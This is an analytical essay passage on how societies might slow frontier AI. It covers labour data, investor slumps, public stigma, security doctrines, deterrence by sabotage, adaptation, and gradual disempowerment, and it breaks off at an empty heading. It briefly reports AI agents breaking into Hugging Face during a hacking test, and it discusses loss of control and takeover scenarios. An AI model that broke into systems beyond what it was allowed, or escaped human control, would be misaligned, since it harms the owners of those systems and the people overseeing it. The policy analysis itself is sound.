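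Governments have a reason to resist a halt, because stopping frontier AI might cause a recession on top of the job losses. Investment in data centres helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% between July and September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically* (2026). But this growth has led to only limited hiring, and voters who get no jobs from it have little reason to protect it. Many have already voted against data centres near their homes.

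The international step is probably the least certain. Sterri and Skjelbred rely on workers in different countries wanting the same thing, but only a country with successful AI companies could tax those companies to compensate its unemployed. A global ban would also need the cooperation of China, which does not allow independent trade unions. But China's government fears unrest and could decide to restrain AI without pressure from unions.

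### What the 2026 labour data show

By early December 2026, the United States had nothing like the mass unemployment that this pathway requires. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to PBS News' *U.S. continues to generate jobs, yet inflation is eroding Americans' spending power* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November. The Korea Times' *US weekly jobless claims fall to 57.5-year low* (2026) notes that the Thanksgiving holiday probably exaggerated the fall, and that some economists attribute low claims to a smaller labour force after the government's immigration crackdown.

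Job losses concentrated in a few occupations can barely show in national figures. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, found employment in American call centres to be 39% below its earlier trend. Yet earlier in 2026 the bank's analysts estimated that AI had added only 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, according to CBS News (2026).

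Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are another measure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026 for which employers cited AI. This was about a fifth of all the cuts it recorded, but fewer than the number of people who claimed benefits in that quiet week in November. In October employers cited AI for just 1,265 cuts. These counts depend on what companies choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI because it expects bad publicity.

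The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoided part of this problem by also surveying companies that did not use AI. Its survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries was published in December. Infobae reports that 11% of the companies that used AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 12% of those that did not use it. Among AI users, 39% had grown. These results make a large wave of hidden AI layoffs unlikely, but they do not establish that AI has no effect, because companies that adopt AI may already have been growing faster.

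The evidence of harm is stronger for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI and compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Some news reports give the earlier figure as 13%, which comes from a different calculation.

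Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young workers have fallen behind mainly because companies hire fewer of them, and to a lesser extent because companies dismiss more of them. The declines occur mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. This pattern gives some reason to suspect that AI is a cause of the declines.

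Payroll records can reveal a change before it appears in national unemployment figures, but they do not establish its cause. The gap between occupations shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of it dates from before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and that sample contains too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

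A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), makes it less likely that ADP's unusual sample created the pattern. It used government records and found fewer early-career hires in industries more exposed to AI. The timing was consistent with an immediate effect after ChatGPT's release, but some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The paper discusses remote work and rising education as possible explanations.

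Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found a more reassuring result. They used a monthly government household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 between June and August 2026. New graduates look for work in summer, and unemployment among them is usually nearly two percentage points higher then than during the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared these months with the previous four summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in 2026 on any of these comparisons, and it still showed no statistically significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

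This design can detect a sudden deterioration for recent graduates as a whole. It is less able to detect a slow one, because harm that began in 2023 would already be part of the baseline. It would also miss harm that affected the comparison groups equally. The result is compatible with the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, since a graduate who cannot get a programming job may still find work in a hospital or a warehouse.

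Some economists blame remote work instead. The Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). LAist reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied federal employment data and the working arrangements of one large technology company. They found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because new employees learn less away from their colleagues.

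The New York researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rate rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points. The evidence from a single company helps explain why managers might avoid inexperienced remote staff, but other companies may behave differently. The averages also end in 2025, before the latest increase in AI use.

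Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work. They also found that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than a correction. Fairlie and Wu, however, found a link in 2026 between unemployment and jobs that people can do remotely, which gives the remote-work explanation some support. Neither explanation covers everything, because the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. General reluctance to hire may explain part of the trouble for both groups.

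This dispute matters less for politics than for economics, because voters can blame AI before economists agree that it is responsible, and many graduates already do. But the affected group is small, most of its members never had the jobs in question, and older workers in those jobs are doing well. Sterri and Skjelbred's own account predicts little solidarity under those conditions.

### When investors stop paying

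The other kind of economic shock, a loss of investor confidence, requires no political movement. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). They first paid from their own cash but increasingly rely on investors. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March, and Alphabet announced in June that it would raise $80 billion, partly or wholly by selling shares. The more these companies depend on outside money, the more a loss of confidence can affect what they build.

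Confidence fell sharply in the autumn. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* summarises a November Wall Street Journal analysis. By then, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 11.6% from its October peak, and the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 48% from its highest price of the year. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the index ended the year nearly 15% below its peak. The Journal's James Mackintosh thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that it is too early to know whether a larger AI bubble will burst too.

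In the worse scenario that Fakti describes, falling share prices make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres. Chipmakers and energy companies then receive fewer orders, their revenues fall, and investment declines further. Returns could disappoint investors, because technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2030, while the highest forecasts of revenue from it are about $3.6 trillion.

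A crash would probably reach training runs through the companies that borrow most. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had bonds yielding almost 18% in late November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* (2026). If new lenders wanted a similar return, interest on a $10 billion loan would be about $1.8 billion a year. Many data centres would not be worth building at that rate, and AI developers that had planned to rent them would have to wait or pay more elsewhere. The developers would also find it harder to raise money themselves. Anthropic's shares were trading well below their initial price within days of its stock market debut, so a further sale would raise less.

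Training runs under way would mostly continue, because the chips are installed and paid for. The next generation of models would be more vulnerable. A developer short of computing power has to divide it between serving paying customers and training a new model that may earn money later. Some developers would cut training to survive, while others would protect it because customers might otherwise leave for a rival's better model.

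Even then, AI would not stop improving. If a company planned to double its computing power in each of the next two years but could not afford any more, it would end up with a quarter of what it planned. It would still have as much as before the crash, and could train models with it. Better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips.

After a crash, people could keep running existing models, and richer companies could buy a bankrupt rival's chips cheaply. This might concentrate AI development in fewer companies without reducing it much. Governments could also keep paying for military and national programmes that do not have to make a profit. A crash confined to American markets might even help another state catch up with the United States.

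For these reasons, a slowdown caused by investors is likely to be temporary unless AI cannot earn enough to cover its costs. Companies could resume larger training runs without a change in the law or a regulator's approval, and cheaper chips and electricity would attract new investment. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites a Wall Street veteran who argues that limits on spending could make the AI boom last longer by preventing the excess that leads to a worse crash. By early December the selling had eased, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies had risen for seven days in a row, as dpa-AFX's *Asian Shares Mostly Higher In Cautious Trade* reports.

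However, the two kinds of shock can affect each other, so a crash could lead to a law. The Democrats' midterm victory contributed to the autumn selling because investors feared that tougher regulation would slow the construction of data centres. Burton (2026) writes in *AI bubble fears* that the result "sparked fears of an AI slowdown". The prospect of regulation might therefore reduce investment before any law passes. If the losses then caused a recession, voters might blame AI companies for the unemployment, even though AI had not taken the jobs. The companies would also have less money for lobbying, and governments would have less growth to protect.

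A crash might equally convince the public that AI was mostly hype. Support for restraint would then fall just when restraint meant giving up less. A government that believed the problem had gone away would have no law ready when investment returned.

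## Response after broad public awareness or a security decision

Governments could also restrain AI without waiting for an accident or a recession. This could happen if people learned what AI companies are trying to build and cared enough to vote for politicians who limited it. Alternatively, a few security officials could conclude that superintelligence endangers their country and act before most voters had thought about it.

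Some of the people building AI take the possibility of a deliberate slowdown seriously. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work at Google DeepMind, list it as one of seven bottlenecks that might hold up progress beyond human-level AI. Most of the others are technical or economic. The researchers think a slowdown could result from foresight as well as from accidents or a backlash, but that economic and military competition might override it.

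### From awareness to law

Advocates of this pathway think many politicians already dislike the idea of companies building something nobody can control, but are afraid to say so first. They expect public disapproval to help produce a law by making it safer for these politicians to act. Suppose a senator has worried about AI for two years and has received twelve letters about it. Then four thousand arrive in one spring, and two colleagues from the other party mention similar numbers. Her view of AI is the same, but she can now sponsor a bill without looking eccentric.

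Legislators may be like the people in the smoke-filled room, who hesitate to act because nobody else seems alarmed. Here, letters serve the purpose of the fire alarm. The public may not have to be passionate about AI, as long as legislators discover that their colleagues share their concern.

### Moral stigma

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public disgust could slow AI more than even strict regulation. He was answering a question about the chance of AGI by 2043, and he thought many forecasters were wrong to assume that the supply of talent and money would keep growing. He argued that people limit the spread of harmful things by treating them as evil, and he expected them to treat AI research that way if it hurt or outraged enough of them.

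He thought the underlying fear already existed, after two centuries of stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, and that events only had to connect it to real products. Job losses might do this within 5 to 20 years, since unemployed lawyers and programmers would have the education, savings and free time to organise. Sexual uses of AI, such as a chatbot that imitates someone's co-worker or a robot with a child's body, could disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. His other main trigger was violence, since terrorists might hack self-driving cars or send drones to assassinate a head of state. AI companies would blame the criminals, but the public might notice that AI was involved every time.

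The stigma would then spread to everyone who dealt with AI companies. A researcher whose parents were ashamed of her job could move to video games or cybersecurity and still be well paid. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too, and a large company might sell its AI division to protect its share price. Banks, law firms and cloud providers might refuse to serve AI companies.

Laws would also be easier to pass and enforce. Miller's precedents are the bans on chemical weapons, which followed public horror at mustard gas in the First World War, and on human cloning, which became taboo in the 1990s. People who consider an activity evil will report it, so governments would need less surveillance to enforce a ban.

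These precedents are weaker than they look, because neither mustard gas nor human cloning ever had many satisfied users. ChatGPT, by contrast, has nearly a billion users, according to Boaz Barak (2026) in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, but does not speak for either. People rarely shun everyone who works in an industry whose products they use, even if they condemn the industry.

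Stigma might also drive out the wrong researchers. Miller observes that people who stay in controversial fields tend to be disagreeable and thick-skinned. If the researchers who care most about public opinion left first, AI companies might advance more slowly but less cautiously. The stigma would also have to be international, but Barak notes that the Chinese public is far more positive about AI than the American public.

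### Why people might prefer a halt to regulation

Some advocates of a halt think society could move quickly from being too calm to govern AI at all to being so alarmed that destroying advanced AI chips seems moderate. If people believed AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, they would not see losing those chips as a great sacrifice.

These advocates also think stopping AI is easier to explain than regulating it. Most regulatory plans depend on details that only experts can check, and voters may not trust governments or companies to get them right. Many people would dislike even a future in which AI remained under control, because they do not want to lose their work, give an AI company or a government that much power, or live in a world where humans no longer matter much.

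Distrust of government can also work against a halt, because voters may doubt that their leaders would give up one of the few growing industries. Leaders may believe that their country will decline without AI and prefer to take the risk. A halt is also harder to write into law than it sounds. Barak lists six things that "pausing AI" could mean, from no longer training larger models to no longer running the ones people already use, and people who support a pause may disagree about which of them they want.

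### Three routes to slower AI

In 2025 Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described three ways societies might slow AI. The three differ mainly in what people fear.

In the route he calls general worries, people object to lost jobs, deepfakes, fraud or harm to children, and few of them need to think about superintelligence. Similar coalitions have slowed genetically modified crops in Europe, nuclear power and human gene editing. For this route to work, AI must spread through the economy, and voters must feel its effects, before superintelligence arrives. The main weakness is that the coalition may restrict only the products on sale, in which case companies could privately develop systems far more capable than anything the public had seen.

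In the existential-risk route, officials come to regard AI itself as a threat to humanity. This has already happened on a small scale in Britain, where such worries helped persuade the government to set up its AI Security Institute. A frightening demonstration might convince a US president to seek a treaty with China. Futerman thinks a determined president might succeed even if much of Washington were opposed, but that it would be harder if lobbying grew stronger or most officials had committed to a race.

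In the national-security route, officials restrain superintelligence because they conclude that it would endanger their own country no matter who built it. They don't need to be concerned about humanity as a whole.

Securitisation makes the national-security route possible but can block the other two. It works only if an audience accepts that a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures, and the response depends largely on which threat they accept. Exceptional powers may be used to stop AI if the audience sees AI itself as the threat, but if they see China as the threat, a pause may look like surrender. Futerman cites Nathan Sears, who studied earlier dangers to humanity and found that governments tended to put narrow national interests first.

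Audiences do not always accept that an issue is a security threat. Attempts to securitise COVID-19 failed in parts of the United States because people worried about the economy. Futerman thought in 2025 that Washington was still far from treating superintelligence as this kind of threat. Officials talked constantly about a race with China, but most meant a general competition in technology, which left room for domestic worries about AI.

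### The valley of doom

Futerman concludes that making a government only partly aware of superintelligence can be dangerous. In his graph, as the government's awareness increases, humanity's safety starts at a moderate level, falls into what he calls the "valley of doom", then rises to its highest level.

When a government does not take superintelligence very seriously, general worries can still slow AI, and small institutions can study its extreme risks. Once officials understand that the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the others, they race to build it, which leaves humanity less safe than before. They stop only if they fully understand the danger. Nobody knows how much safety humanity needs to survive, so even the level before the race may not be enough.

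The curve has this shape only if officials grasp AI's power before its danger, believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage, and fear a rival more than the technology. A fuller understanding also has to favour restraint. Futerman admits that "awareness" combines several things that may not increase together.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, helps separate them. The writers' employers include ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper mainly classifies what experts believe. Its categories fit Futerman's curve fairly well.

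| What officials believe | Name of the doctrine | Place on the curve | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will replace many workers but leave world politics much as it is | Replacement | Left | Ordinary regulation and economic competition |
| The first country to build superintelligence will control it and dominate the rest | Dominance | Valley | A race, or attacks on rival projects |
| Nobody will be able to control superintelligence | Extinction | Right | A halt, if rivals will join |

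People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. A government that learned at the same time that AI was powerful and hard to control might therefore never enter the valley, while one that trusted its engineers might never leave it. Amadori and colleagues also warn that countries with different doctrines could come into conflict. A country that expected the winner to dominate might take extreme measures against a rival that saw AI as an ordinary industry, and the rival would regard those measures as unprovoked.

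The valley creates a dilemma for anyone thinking of alerting a government. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 60% chance of survival if officials remain mostly unaware, 30% if they stop in the valley and 90% if they get across. Alerting them then helps only if they have a better than even chance of getting across. If the chance of survival with mostly unaware officials were only 35%, alerting them would help if they had more than about an 8% chance of getting across.

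### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even officials who care only about national survival should reject the proposal that the United States race to build superintelligence, as it raced to build the atomic bomb. They accept the proposal's two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed, but argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

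The race might start a war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, and hope to keep the conflict limited. Secrecy would probably not prevent this, because others can observe the construction and electricity use of such a large project. The project would have to stop spies from stealing its research to keep its lead, but doing so would give rivals more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

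A country that avoided war might still lose control of its own AI system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. Only very rapid progress is likely to create such an advantage, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and a race encourages people to skip them.

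Even a controlled superintelligence would threaten the political system of the country that built it, because the few people in charge of an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own legislature and courts. This might happen in the United States even if the government raced to build superintelligence to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same (10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so *q* > 1/9). Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give a country enough confidence to hold back.

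But this depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If the only country to race scored 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if the rival was at least 50% likely to hold back too. If the only country to race scored 12, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who trust their engineers to control superintelligence may well see the situation that way.

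Governments might race to build superintelligence even if they believed it posed a serious risk of extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the officials consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If a treaty with inspections cut the second risk to 5%, they would not.

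Inspections usually raise a problem, because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be manageable for superintelligence, since the largest data centres are easy to see and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computation. Barak also warns that developers might disguise training as the ordinary running of a finished model.

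In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Such models can show that a pathway is coherent, but not that governments see the payoffs as the modellers do.

### Restraint through sabotage

Rivals could also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, describes the methods as cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes on computing and power infrastructure.

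Sabotage could begin covertly, with a foreign agent corrupting the data for a training run so that engineers lose four months trying to find out why an expensive model is useless. If the project continued, the attacks could become more open and destructive. A government that expected this might decide not to start the project, even if its voters had never heard of superintelligence.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre but not an improved algorithm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that AI projects would also have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists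 from stealing the technology, yet open enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage them.

The threat may also lack credibility. Bombing a data centre would drastically escalate the rivalry between the United States and China, and most past sabotage has happened in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who thought of AI as ordinary software would not expect an attack or risk war by launching one.

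A government might try to escape the threat by putting its data centres under a mountain or the sea. If it believed they were safe, the threat would no longer restrain it. Even a suspicion that the other side had a hidden site could restart the race. Better chips and algorithms would also make superintelligence easier to build over time, so the arrangement would probably not last.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that powerful states would threaten a rival's project anyway if they thought it endangered their survival. On this view, governments can choose only whether to make those threats more predictable. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that an open race could also lead to war and that deterrence might at least gain time for technical safety research.

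As Futerman acknowledges, the Manhattan Trap and the sabotage proposal both depend on the belief that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and experts disagree about this. If officials stopped believing it, they would have much less reason to sign a treaty or sabotage a rival, but they might still want to win the technology race. The security route to a slowdown therefore requires officials to believe both that superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth a great effort to stop and that their own chance of using it safely is low.

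### Obstacles to the awareness route

Public concern about AI may remain shallow and matter little in elections. Barak contrasts the rapid response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and warns that AI may be more like climate change, with effects that are gradual and politically disputed until late. Advocates can reply that a small minority of committed voters may be enough. If 2.5% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by five percentage points, which would decide many close elections.

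AI companies might use their money to defeat those candidates, or persuade them to accept a weaker law. Their argument that limits on American companies would help China also appeals to officials in the valley. Campaigners can offer legislators volunteers and votes, and Futerman wants people worried about extinction to join unions and other groups in a broad coalition. But such a coalition might settle for job protections and child-safety rules. He therefore wants its members to support each other's demands, so that the final deal also limits development.

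Opinion could also split by party. Barak considers fear or dislike of AI one of the rare feelings that Democratic and Republican voters share, which is some reason to think a split is avoidable. However, voters who share a dislike may still want different laws, and politicians often oppose a measure because the other party proposed it. A party with a large enough majority could pass a domestic law alone. A treaty is harder, because two-thirds of the US Senate must approve it and neither party is likely to have that many seats.

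### Restrictions that concentrate power

Barak mainly objects that broad restrictions could give a few people too much power. If only governments and AI companies could use the best models, journalists, courts and ordinary citizens would be less able to check what they did. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, but not broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

He illustrates the danger with an imagined chain of events. People blame AI for job losses, and their anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best systems remain in use for AI research and national security, where the public cannot see them. China begins a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes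 it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

A pause could also strengthen the companies that are already ahead. Barak compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave a lasting advantage to countries that had already tested weapons. Companies that could not train new models might compete even harder to sell their existing ones. Very intrusive inspections could also become a source of power.

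Supporters of restraint can answer that a race would concentrate power too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret government project to build superintelligence would face less public scrutiny than almost any pause. The events in Barak's example also happen under one kind of restriction, which limits public access while private development continues. Futerman sees the same weakness in a coalition that regulates only products.

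A pause on training could do the opposite and leave finished models in public hands. Barak himself says that a verified pause should be an option. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combines restraint with open research and wide access to AI. Such a plan would spread power only if governments also obeyed the limits in their own military and intelligence laboratories, where violations would be hardest for outsiders to detect.

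## No halt: adaptation, inaction and responses that come too late

Every pathway described so far could end in restraint, but AI development may also continue. Societies might adapt to each new system well enough to avoid disaster, or do so little that people slowly lose control of their institutions. Governments might decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the means to do it.

### Adapting to AI that already exists

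Adaptation means reducing the harm that a given AI capability causes once people have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with measures that change which systems companies build or release. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of events. A company develops a system, people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can discourage the dangerous use (avoidance), keep it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to its computers. The company could make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such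 emails, and keep false documents among the real ones so a thief can't trust what he steals.

Much of this is the ordinary work of government. Legislatures can punish election interference, require a human to approve high-stakes decisions, or compensate victims of cyberattacks. Clear liability rules establish who pays when a system fails, which gives companies a reason to make their systems safer.

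Societies have to keep repeating three steps: identify and assess the risks of new systems, choose responses, then carry out those responses and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience.

The speed of the cycle matters as much as its quality. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. A government needs 27 months to deal with the threat: three to notice it, six to choose a response and eighteen to get the software repaired. If criminals get a similar model after six months, hospitals are exposed for 21 months. If the company instead lets hospitals use the model nine months before anyone else, and the government starts work then, the exposure falls to 12 months. Adaptation and a modest slowdown can therefore support each other, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release.

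The cycle can fail at any step. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the causes of harm from AI are often harder to trace. Some damage also makes later adaptation harder. Mass unemployment could cause unrest that leaves a government less able to help the unemployed.

The first step depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes limits in the European Union's reporting rules, and notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. The Act also leaves out defence, labour market disruption and the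 concentration of power.

### Whether AI spreads slowly enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think institutions will usually have time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, however good the invention is. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

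Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals that have seen AI tools fail have good reason to wait. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. They therefore want governments to focus on resilience. They mostly oppose attempts to restrict access to powerful models, because they think these would concentrate the market in a few companies and fail badly once a model leaked.

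The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. Unemployment in the United States stayed low all year, even though young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with nearly 53% of the population using it within three years. It also found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI, but that their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was still at an early stage.

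Narayanan and Kapoor object that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they depend on a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of all working hours. These figures are now old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Misuse is a harder case for the argument that societies can adapt to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It expresses hope that defenders will benefit more than attackers, as they did from earlier software that found flaws far faster than people could. But it also notes that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites, and describes schools, hospitals and power grids as being at real risk now. It calls the US government's work on resilience underwhelming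 and blames decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. The paper maintains that adaptation could work, but admits that governments have not yet invested enough in it.

The claim that risks arise only from deployment looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, not while working for a customer. AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than factories adopted electricity, as Anthropic's coding figures show, so AI could speed up AI research long before it changes most other work.

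Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. Even an improved system cannot learn whether a drug works until patients take it. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

### Losing influence without a disaster

Adaptation may also fail without a dramatic event to reveal it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tried to seize power.

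Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and run offices, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The researchers think this second kind of influence may be more important, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

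Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them for labor, spending and taxes, and AI could remove that dependence. If AI does most of the work, wages will no longer provide most people's income, and companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to pay for schools. Its position would resemble that of states that live on oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not.

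A hypothetical country gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 5% from taxes on AI companies. Over twenty years, these shares reverse. A general strike would once have emptied the treasury within months, so ministers negotiated with unions. Now a strike hardly affects revenue. Elections still take place and the economy is growing, but the unions have lost their strongest leverage over the government.

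People might notice that AI is replacing them in jobs and decisions and still fail to stop it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. Employers of human workers must also follow minimum wage laws, safety rules and payroll tax requirements that mostly don't apply to AI systems. When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

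The systems that should correct each other may instead fail together. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies can use the profits from automation to influence both the state and public opinion, as tobacco companies used their own profits for decades. AI companies were already lobbying against restrictions in 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version of gradual disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but no longer decide much, from an extreme one, in which people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. The mild version may be harder to resist because every familiar measure of prosperity would be rising.

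### What resistance could change

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this argument treats technology as developing by itself while society only watches, and that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening, form movements and resist. Their interpretations matter even when they are wrong, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

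Jedlička expects conflict to begin before AI is powerful enough to displace everyone. He calls this a social singularity, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than its arrival. The local votes against data centres are a small, imperfect example of the resistance he has in mind.

Jedlička is right that the gradual story leaves out much of politics. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that people would be losing the power to make their objections count. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes countermobilisation and lock-in, so resistance could fail or provoke a harsher response. He shows that more futures are possible than the gradual story contains, but not that the good ones are likely.

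The disagreement is partly about timing. Strikes and tax revolts work best while governments still depend on workers, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Institutions built during that period may last. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government remained accountable to voters despite the oil money. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their case does not show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

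### When governments can no longer act

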